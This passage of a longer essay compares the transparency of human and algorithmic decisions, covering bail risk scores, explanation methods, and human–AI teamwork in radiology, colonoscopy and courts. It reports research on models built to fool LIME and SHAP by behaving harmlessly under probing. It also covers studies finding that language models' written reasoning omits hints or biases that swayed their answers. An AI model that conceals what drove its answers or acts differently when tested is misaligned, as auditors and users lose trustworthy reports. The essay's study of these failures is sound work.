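The Public Safety Assessment form gives no reason why a recent missed court date is worth two points. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the rounded weights seem to be odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that a fact doubles the odds of the bad outcome. In the kind of regression that produces these ratios, the ratios for two facts are multiplied, so adding them as points is a shortcut. Outsiders can notice and criticise a choice like this only if they can see the weights.

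A simple model may still be secret. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to a weighted sum, but the company that sells it publishes little about how it works, so defendants cannot check their scores. Even an interpretable score shows only how the score was calculated, not why a judge who read it then jailed someone.

Choosing a readable model does not always reduce accuracy. The two-fact formula, for example, was as accurate as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that machine learning helps most with complex data such as images, sound and text, whereas risk scores usually use a short list of facts. A points score is therefore a realistic option for bail decisions but a poor substitute for software that reads scans or whole case files.

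### Explanations fitted to an opaque model

When a model is too complicated to read, developers often fit a simpler model to its answers and present that as an explanation. Researchers explained the decisions of Harris County magistrates in the same way, by fitting small decision trees to them. A simple model can closely match the answers it was fitted to and still be wrong about their cause.

Suppose an opaque model flags every defendant who has no fixed address, which is 300 people out of 1,000. Of those 300, 250 have also missed a court date, as have 50 of the 700 with an address. Someone who sees the flags and the attendance records might explain that the model flags people who have missed court. That explanation matches the model's decisions for 900 of the 1,000 people (the 250 who were flagged and had missed court, and the 650 who were not flagged and had not), but the model never used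 attendance. It would still flag a defendant with no fixed address who believed the explanation and attended every future hearing.

Changing details of the case would expose the mistake. Deleting the missed court date from a defendant's file leaves the flag in place, while adding an address removes it. LIME, a popular method of explaining opaque models, uses this idea. It creates many variations of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to those outputs.

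A dishonest developer can also defeat explanation methods that test a model on artificial variations of a case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race in realistic cases but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked like one of these variations. The explanations could then point to the harmless factor. An investigator therefore needs altered cases that the model cannot distinguish from real ones, such as two complete applications that differ only in the name.

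### A language model's written reasoning

A language model can write reasons as fluently as a judge, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. But that text need not mention everything that affected the answer. Researchers test it much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
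3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the written reasoning admits to using the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations mention hints that swayed their answers. One hint was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Hints of this kind swayed the models, but when the researchers read 426 explanations for swayed answers, they found only one that mentioned the hint.

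Later models that reason at length did better but still usually failed to mention the hints they used. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. These rates do not show that models are more candid than the people choosing stockings, because those people faced a different and subtler influence.

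The same problem appeared in Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring decisions, where models that favoured black and female candidates gave no sign in their written reasoning that race or sex had played a part.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models more complicated clues that they could use only by working through several steps. The models' written reasoning almost always showed how they had used the clue. So an institution can put more trust in a model's written calculation of, for example, a criminal sentence under complicated guidelines. It has less reason to assume that a candidate's name had no effect just because the model didn't mention it, because a name can affect an answer without any calculation.

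Much newer models have replaced all of these, and findings about language models go out of date quickly, as Queen and Zou showed. The 2025 figures are therefore a reason to test current models rather than an estimate of how they behave. An institution can run the hint test on its own model by giving it the same cases with and without a fact that should be irrelevant.

### Scoring people and models

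The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. The column for interpretable models assumes that their owners publish the factors and weights.

| | People | Interpretable models | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stating a reason | Good, when they take the trouble | Limited to the items and points | Good |
| Stating the true cause | Unreliable, especially for unexpected influences | Exact, for the score itself | Unreliable, especially for influences that need no working out |
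| Allowing inspection | Poor | Good | Poor, since nobody can read billions of weights as reasons |
| Allowing tests on altered cases | Difficult | Easy, even by hand | Good, if investigators have access |

People and language models have similar strengths and weaknesses in explaining their decisions, but models are easier to test because a person shown an altered file remembers the first version. Using invented cases to test people doesn't fully solve this, since San Diego's judges gave weight to local ties in invented cases but apparently not in real hearings. Karvonen and Marks found that models can also behave differently in a bare test and in realistic use, so the altered cases need to resemble the real work. Even good tests reveal only the influences that someone has thought to vary, whereas a reader can spot an unexpected item in a published points score.

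## Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people

People often misreport why they made a decision, yet courts and employers still let them make decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) therefore suspect a double standard when people reject an algorithm because its workings are hard to follow. Their critics have found good reasons to inspect machines more closely than people, but no good reason to give someone a fuller explanation of a machine's decision than of a person's.

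### The argument for a single standard

In steps, the argument is:

1. Human decision-makers are opaque, because the reasons they give may not match what went on in their minds.
2. We still accept a decision as justified if the person can explain it by what they believed and what they were trying to achieve.
3. Software can supply explanations of much the same kind.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
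5. So algorithms owe people explanations of this kind, and no more.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation. They object only to demands that the explanation reveal a machine's inner workings, a level of detail nobody requires of a judge. They point out that even in court some human reasoning gets little review, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

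They also suspected that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues later supported this, and Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people do the same with doctors' decisions.

### Dennett's three levels of explanation

The second and third steps rely on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels of explaining what something does. At the physical level, we use physics and chemistry. At the design level, we look at how the parts work together and what they are for. A small child can operate a video recorder at this level, knowing what each button is meant to do but nothing about electronics.

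At the intentional level, we explain behaviour by beliefs and aims. In one of Zerilli and colleagues' examples, Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she thinks she spent too much last week and wants to save for a house. A description of her billions of neurons would be more complete, but it would be useless to a friend wondering why she didn't come out.

A bail score can be described at the same levels. We can say that currents flow through a chip, or that the program adds two points for a recent missed court date and compares the total with a cut-off. We can also speak as if the software had a mind and say it "believes" that a man who missed court last year will probably do so again.

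Zerilli and colleagues think software can already provide explanations close to the intentional level. They borrow four kinds of explanation from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues on how people perceive algorithmic decisions. In the study's car insurance example, an insurer could tell a driver which facts raised or lowered the price, how often similar drivers got the cheapest rate, what happened to one similar customer, or what would have changed the result. The driver might, for instance, have qualified for the cheapest rate by doing no more than 10 per cent of their driving at night.

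However, Dennett held that an explanation by beliefs and aims is legitimate only if it helps us reliably predict what the person or machine will do next. Ebbesen and Konecni's research on criminal courts suggests that many human explanations would fail that test. The second step may therefore accurately describe the standard we accept, while that standard is too low.

### Faults that only the design explains

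Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, make two replies. The first starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people in October 2018. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

At the intentional level, the software "believed" the aircraft was going up and "decided" to bring it down. That explanation makes the software look reasonable and gives an engineer nothing to fix. Many different designs could have produced the same false belief. In this one, a single bad reading could cause a disaster, and investigators could find that fault only by studying the design.

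People malfunction too. If someone with a neurological disorder swears uncontrollably at strangers, we explain it by the disorder rather than by a wish to insult them. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design-level explanations matter for people as well, but we rarely have them because we know much less about how a brain produces beliefs than about how software works.

We can also change software much more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's, and that we should therefore hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency by default. Other considerations may outweigh this default, such as the benefit of a powerful but opaque system.

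The point about control is sound, and it means that the people who build and choose the software owe the extra transparency. But institutions also control many of the conditions under which people make decisions. Harris County could have given its hearing officers more time, better records or a checklist. An inquiry into an officer's bad decision can examine those arrangements even though it cannot examine the officer's brain.

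Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this, since they favour independent reviews of high-stakes decisions, whether people or machines make them. The crash also does not show that people affected by a machine's decision deserve a fuller explanation than people affected by a human one. The families would want to know about the sensor, just as a defendant would want to know that a judge had read the wrong file.

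### Systems without reasons to report

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second reply is that some systems have no reasons that we could put into words. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers that each represent the colour of a pixel. One of the things it relies on might be a combination such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where x₁ is the number for the first pixel, and so on. This may help the network find dogs, but it does not correspond to any ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs. Someone might discover that making the second pixel blue would change the answer for one picture. On the next picture the same change might do nothing, so the explanation fails Dennett's test. A simpler model fitted to the network might give readable reasons, but nobody could confirm that they were the network's own. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems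 only the design level is left.

For a large network, though, a design-level explanation may be a list of calculations that no applicant could use. The reply is also weaker for bail or hiring, where the inputs are often facts such as an address rather than pixels. Tests on altered cases can show which of these facts matter, even if the steps in between are unclear. If the tests showed no stable pattern, the system would fail even the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose, and a court should not use it.

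A language model can always offer a reason for its decision, but that reason still has to pass Dennett's test. An institution could ask the model why it rejected one applicant, use the answer to predict its decisions on the next hundred, and count how many predictions were right. It could test a recruiter the same way.

### Whether machines fail in less familiar ways

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, does not dispute that machines may be as transparent as people. He objects that human opacity is stable and much the same in everyone, because our mental processes evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.

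Hill's extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. We can be confident that no official would do that, however little we know about an official's brain. Hill's more ordinary worry is that a machine may discriminate in new ways, whereas we have learned to expect the ways people discriminate. He says he would also distrust new kinds of people who changed as fast as software, so he does not favour people simply for being human.

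One experiment supports him on how predictable machines are. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students practised landing a spaceship in a computer game, then watched the first part of recorded landings by a person and by an AI system and guessed whether each would succeed. The researchers had adapted the game so that the person and the AI performed equally well. When students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70 per cent of the person's successes and 66 per cent of the failures, compared with 62 and 54 per cent for the AI. They did not realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. Results were similar when they did not know who was flying, so the cause was probably the AI's unusual technique of coming down outside the target and sliding across to it.

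That system learned by trial and error. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might share more of our weaknesses. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models puzzles about which of two events best explained how a story ended. People were right 85 per cent of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved, but 49 per cent of the time on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed. Some of this agreement may come from flawed puzzles, since both people and models would appear to fail if the official answer was wrong.

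*Humanity's First Exam* gives some contrary evidence. Individual people answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, and the best models did better on the exam as a whole. But most of the models' errors were in visual perception, and people typically solved the visual questions in about a minute. The researchers kept only questions that most people got right and some model got wrong, so the exam is a poor sample of tasks in general.

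Models also differ from one another. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85 per cent of participants answered correctly. Eleven strong models all got 261 of them right, and nine or more models failed on only two questions, so most failures were particular to a few models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), reversing the answers to a survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The same change lowered it by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and raised it by 0.5 points for a Qwen model.

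The hiring audits fit Hill's worry about discrimination. In one, the racial bias reversed between GPT-3.5 and most later models, which an employer could not have predicted from experience with human recruiters. But Hill overstates how uniform people are, since Harris County's magistrates often disagreed about similar defendants.

Training on human text has therefore made language models more like us without making them predictable. People may be especially likely to misjudge a capable model. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing how a model did on one question and guessing how it would do on another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because its successes lead people to trust it with tasks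 it does badly.

Better explanations would not solve this problem, and Hill acknowledges that a plausible explanation can hide a dangerous process. His argument instead supports testing a model on a wide range of cases, including easy ones, and retesting it after every update.

### Reasons as commitments

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks the argument for a single standard leaves out the commitment people usually take on when they give a reason. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, colleagues will criticise her if she ignores experience in the next case. She may therefore start to give it weight, so her explanation can become true of later decisions even if it was false of the first.

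Peters finds support in research on choice blindness. In follow-ups to the experiment with switched photographs, participants who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when asked again. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback about people's political opinions changed those opinions, and the change could last a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

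A program that explains another program's decisions does not change how that program makes them. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but a separate explanation program attributes the predictions to age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who decided by ethnicity but gave age as the reason might begin to decide by age.

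Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason. Part of his evidence that people usually keep to their stated reasons is that others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. In a court, that may only be because nobody compares one ruling with the next. When the magistrates in Dhami's study explained their decisions, for example, they left out influential facts. Keeping to a reason is also no virtue if the reason was a pretext, or if a researcher had planted the opinion it supports, as in Strandberg's study.

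Language models that reason in writing before they answer do not quite fit Peters's account, because what they write can affect the answer. But nothing ensures that a model will apply the same reasons in the next case unless someone supplies them again. Peters is right to warn that an explanation in ordinary words may lead people to assume, wrongly, that the software is bound by the reasons given.

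### Privacy, scale and the cost in accuracy

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, but do not develop, people's right to privacy as another reason for unequal standards. Software has no private life to protect, so an inspector can copy a hiring model and record its output for thousands of invented applications. Reading a recruiter's private messages to learn what influenced them would be an intrusion. However, explaining an algorithm's decision can expose the people in its data. One of the sample insurance explanations describes "Claire", a 38-year-old customer who drove 850 miles a month and had an accident the following year.

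Another reason to expect more transparency from algorithms is that one algorithm can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, such as those of a supreme court or an official who can send an army to war, and argue that higher stakes call for more transparency from anyone. Under that principle, a widely used algorithm would still need to be more transparent than one hearing officer. Inspecting the algorithm also costs less per case. A $100,000 inspection would cost $1 a case for a model that decides 100,000 cases and $100 a case for an officer who decides 1,000.

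Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could exclude the best systems from the fields where they would help most. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise thinks that full transparency may be too much to require before trusting AI in science, since research done entirely by people is uncertain too.

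van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked 36 members of the British public about this choice. The participants heard from experts and debated for five days, then chose among three systems. One was less accurate than human experts but fully explained, another matched the experts and was partly explained, and the third was more accurate than the experts but unexplained.

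| Use | Share choosing the most accurate, unexplained system |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 86% |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 92% |
| Recruitment | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 22% |

One group discussing kidney transplants suggested that recipients did not need to be told the reasons for the decision, writing, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Patients who did not get a kidney might want an explanation. People who favoured explanations thought these would help someone do better next time and make bias easier to find.

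The organisers chose the accuracy levels to force a choice between accuracy and transparency. Courts may not face that choice, since a risk score that defendants can read need not be less accurate. Where complex models do predict better, as with medical scans, letting inspectors test them takes money and time but doesn't make the models less accurate.

Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint about the House of Lords, because the systems they did not want strict rules to exclude are the ones most likely to be much better than people.

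### Principles for AI applied to people

The economist Jason Collins reverses the double standard in *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire published in Behavioral Scientist. He imagines that algorithms have always made society's decisions and that institutions are now starting to use people instead. He proposes four principles like those that organisations adopt for AI, covering bias, transparency, consistency and scientific quality, and shows that people fall short of all four. For example, when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated only .63. And no one can examine a person's "training data", which would be everything that had ever happened to them.

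Collins assumes fairly simple algorithms that always give the same answer to the same inputs, and many language models do not. His reversal still helps sort the demands people make of AI. Human decision-makers could also meet some of them. For example, a hospital can show its pathologists the same slide twice, and a court can record what happened to the people each judge released. Institutions that require such checks of software have no good excuse for not requiring them of staff. People cannot meet other demands, such as access to training data, but that is no reason to exempt software that can.

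Whether an officer or a program sets bail, a defendant in D. M.'s position should learn which facts counted against him, how to dispute them and what would have changed the result. The explanation "based on all your priors" would be inadequate from either. An independent inspector should have access to the program's billions of weights, which the defendant does not need, as well as to its training data and a record of the choices behind it, including what it predicts and who set the cut-off. The inspector should also be free to test the program on altered cases before the county adopts it and each time the developer changes it. The county cannot inspect its officers this way, but it can compare their rulings on similar cases and check whether the reasons they give predict their later rulings.

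## What happens when a person decides with an algorithm's advice

Many courts, hospitals and employers show their staff an algorithm's recommendation and leave the final decision to them. Supporters of this arrangement often hope for human–AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In experiments, advice has made people more accurate on average, but the pair has still done worse than the better of the two alone.

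### What a pair needs to beat both of its members

Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI in 80, and their errors are unrelated.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person and the AI agree in 62 cases and are both right in 56 of them, so advice should change the result only in the other 38. A person who could always tell whose answer was right would get 94 cases right. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give 75 on average, and always siding with the AI would give 80. The pair therefore achieves synergy only if the person settles more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly.

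A person advised by an AI can be more accurate than the AI alone only if the person is right in some cases that the AI gets wrong. The person also needs some way to recognise those cases. Knowing that the AI is more accurate in general doesn't help, because the best use of that knowledge is to follow the AI every time. A fact that the AI lacks might help, such as that a defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

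### The average result of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 results, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (margin of error 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone by 0.64. This gain is the relevant figure if the law requires a person to decide, but an institution that is free to automate should look at the loss.

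Pairs achieved an average synergy of 0.46 where people were better than the AI on their own. Where the AI was better, adding a person led to a loss of 0.54. One group of experimenters found both patterns with the same set-up. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, and together they reached 90 per cent.

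Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to doubt the AI, though they did not test this. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements they studied. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference on average.

Most of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the average was −0.27. For open-ended work such as writing, it was +0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. A bail decision is clearly a choice from fixed options, whereas drafting a treatment plan is closer to open-ended work.

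The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they predate current models. AI now does better than people at more tasks, which should make losses from adding a person more common. But a doctor can question a current language model about its answer, which may make mistakes easier to find than when a system gave only a score. The figure of −0.23 is therefore a poor estimate for today's systems. Combining a person with an AI still helps only if the two make different errors and there is a way to tell which is right.

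### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn how to use the advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the same results. Only 10 included a condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants could hardly learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

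The table gives average synergy, with the range in which the true figure probably lies.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The apparent gain from combining explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its range includes a loss. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

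If the pattern is real, one reason may be that an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive until people learn how far to trust it. Bail judges also get little feedback, so giving them explanations of a risk score could do more harm than good.

### Why advice failed to help radiologists on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how people misuse good advice. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's estimates of the chance of each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

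The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists. The radiologists and the AI therefore made different errors, but the radiologists couldn't tell well enough which answer to trust.

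Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists changed their minds:

log(odds after advice) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before advice)

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they do not. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI would be to give its estimate if the patient had the condition than if they did not. Someone who reasons perfectly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own opinion (d = 1), and would adjust the strength of the AI's evidence for what they had already seen. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. They also treated the AI's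 estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at.

Giving good advice too little weight only wastes some of it, but ignoring the overlap between the algorithm's evidence and one's own can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 40 per cent. The AI usually gives 50 per cent for shadows like this, but this time it gives 30. The lower figure is mildly reassuring, so the radiologist's estimate should fall. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's figure is also based on the shadow will compare it with the 10 per cent rate among all patients and be alarmed. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist's estimate would rise from 40 to about 50 per cent.

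Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. The AI would decide cases where its estimate was fairly certain, and radiologists would decide many of the uncertain ones. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If the cost were high enough, radiologists would take part in about half.

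The AI dates from 2019, and the experiment did not test whether training could correct the radiologists' mistakes. If training could, showing them the AI's estimate would become the best choice for many more patients.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Telling people to trust an AI more will tend to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, unless they also get better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

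Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance on AI in ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. Under-reliance was the bigger problem. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it correctly contradicted their first answer, but kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it.

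In the earlier example of 100 cases, a person with these habits would accept the AI's correction in about 8 of the 24 cases where only the AI was right, and keep the right answer in about 11 of the 14 where only the person was right. With the 56 cases both got right, that makes about 75 correct answers, more than the person's 70 but fewer than the AI's 80. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average where the AI was better than the person.

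Doctors can make both errors with newer systems too. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors made diagnoses with help from an agent built on a language model. The agent helped them most with the rarest diseases, where they had been least accurate on their own. But some gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one.

### Whether advice erodes skill

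A person who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

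A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than loss of skill. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients even when they used the AI. An earlier trial had found that this AI raised detection by about a fifth, so we might have expected aided examinations to beat the old rate of 28.4 per cent. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both the aided and unaided rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

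By contrast, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection in examinations without AI did not decline. The study followed one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced maintained a high rate without it, and the others showed no significant change.

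Patients seem to benefit when doctors use AI during colonoscopies. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where the AI raised adenoma detection for both weak and strong doctors. Loss of skill would still matter when the AI breaks down, or when a hospital relies on the doctor to notice the AI's mistakes.

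### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people handle an algorithm's advice badly, an institution can ask for their judgement without showing them the advice. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person settles it.

When people are right with probability p and the AI with probability m, and all their errors are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

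p × m + p × (1 − m) × p + (1 − p) × m × p

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With p at 0.7 and m at 0.8, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 0.83, so the tree is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. It needs a second person in 38 of 100 cases, for a total of 138 human judgements. A majority vote among people, with a third voting only when the first two disagree, would be right in about 78 of 100 cases and need 242 judgements.

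Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the method on six sets of real decisions in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. It was more accurate than the majority vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone each time. People and AI were often wrong on the same cases, so the second person corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than the formula assumes.

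The tree was more accurate than people who had an algorithm's advice on all ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, by an average of 4.45 points. The table shows how each method settled disagreements.

| | Person with advice | Second person in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first answer wrong: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first answer right: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

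The tree gained because the second person had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than advice, but the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Every 100 cases included about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in about 21 of them. At the rates in the table, the second person would also settle about 21 correctly, which is no better than siding with the AI every time. A court might still prefer advice if it feared the algorithm's mistakes more than its own.

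The choice of second person also matters. When the first person was among the weakest third, the tree did 17 points better than advice with a strong tiebreaker and about one point worse with a weak one. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for cases where a colleague and the AI disagree. However, Berger and colleagues assembled these trees afterwards from judgements people had made separately. A doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may look harder at the case, or guess which answer came from the AI.

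People who decide without AI can still make similar errors to one another. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants diagnosing cancer without AI were right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 71 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote could have reached 76 per cent. When participants had the AI's help during the task, their remaining errors were more varied and they gained more from voting.

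Groups that combine people and AI models have done best on questions with many possible answers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of models beat 85 per cent of the doctors, but groups containing both doctors and models were the most accurate. Adding even one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to a group of models, because the models often made mistakes on cases that doctors got right.

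One reason may be that two diagnosticians who err independently will seldom name the same wrong disease, so their agreement is strong evidence, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Combining the diagnoses also required a weighting scheme based on past performance data, which the confirmation tree does not need. The researchers used written cases rather than real patients, and models such as GPT-4 that newer ones have since surpassed. If current models seldom miss a diagnosis that doctors would get right, adding a doctor will help less.

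### When a human reviewer adds accuracy

Many governments rely on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such review. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that it works, and most research suggests that people cannot do it reliably. Green argues that requiring review that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe and lets the agency and the software company blame a junior employee for the algorithm's errors. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show that the planned review works and win public approval.

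The experiments support Green's doubts about review in general, but they also suggest when a reviewer can help. Reviewers are more likely to help when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, as the radiologists did when they had a clinical history. It also helps if they are good at the task unaided, reach a view before seeing the algorithm's answer, and learn afterwards which judgement was right. A clerk who has the same record as the algorithm, sees its recommendation first and never learns the outcome has little chance of improving on it, and almost none with only a minute per case.

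An institution can test whether a reviewer helps by counting both the right and wrong changes the reviewer makes, as Meehl wanted to do with experts' exceptions. Most of the bail judges whose overrides Angelova and colleagues studied would have failed this test.

A hospital can often run the check by following up its patients, but a court cannot see how the people it jailed would have behaved if released, so it would need a comparison like the Dane County trial. Either could also stop asking people to review every case. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure, so a hospital could send them those cases without the AI's answer.

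## Moral reasons for leaving a decision to a person

Someone can accept all the evidence on accuracy and still think only a person should decide whether another person goes to jail. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguishes law from medicine. If an AI diagnoses illness more accurately than a doctor, he says, a patient has little reason to prefer the doctor just for being human. Success in law is harder to measure, so Wu doesn't expect most of the legal system to be fully automated for quite some time.

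### Decisions that set aims as well as predict

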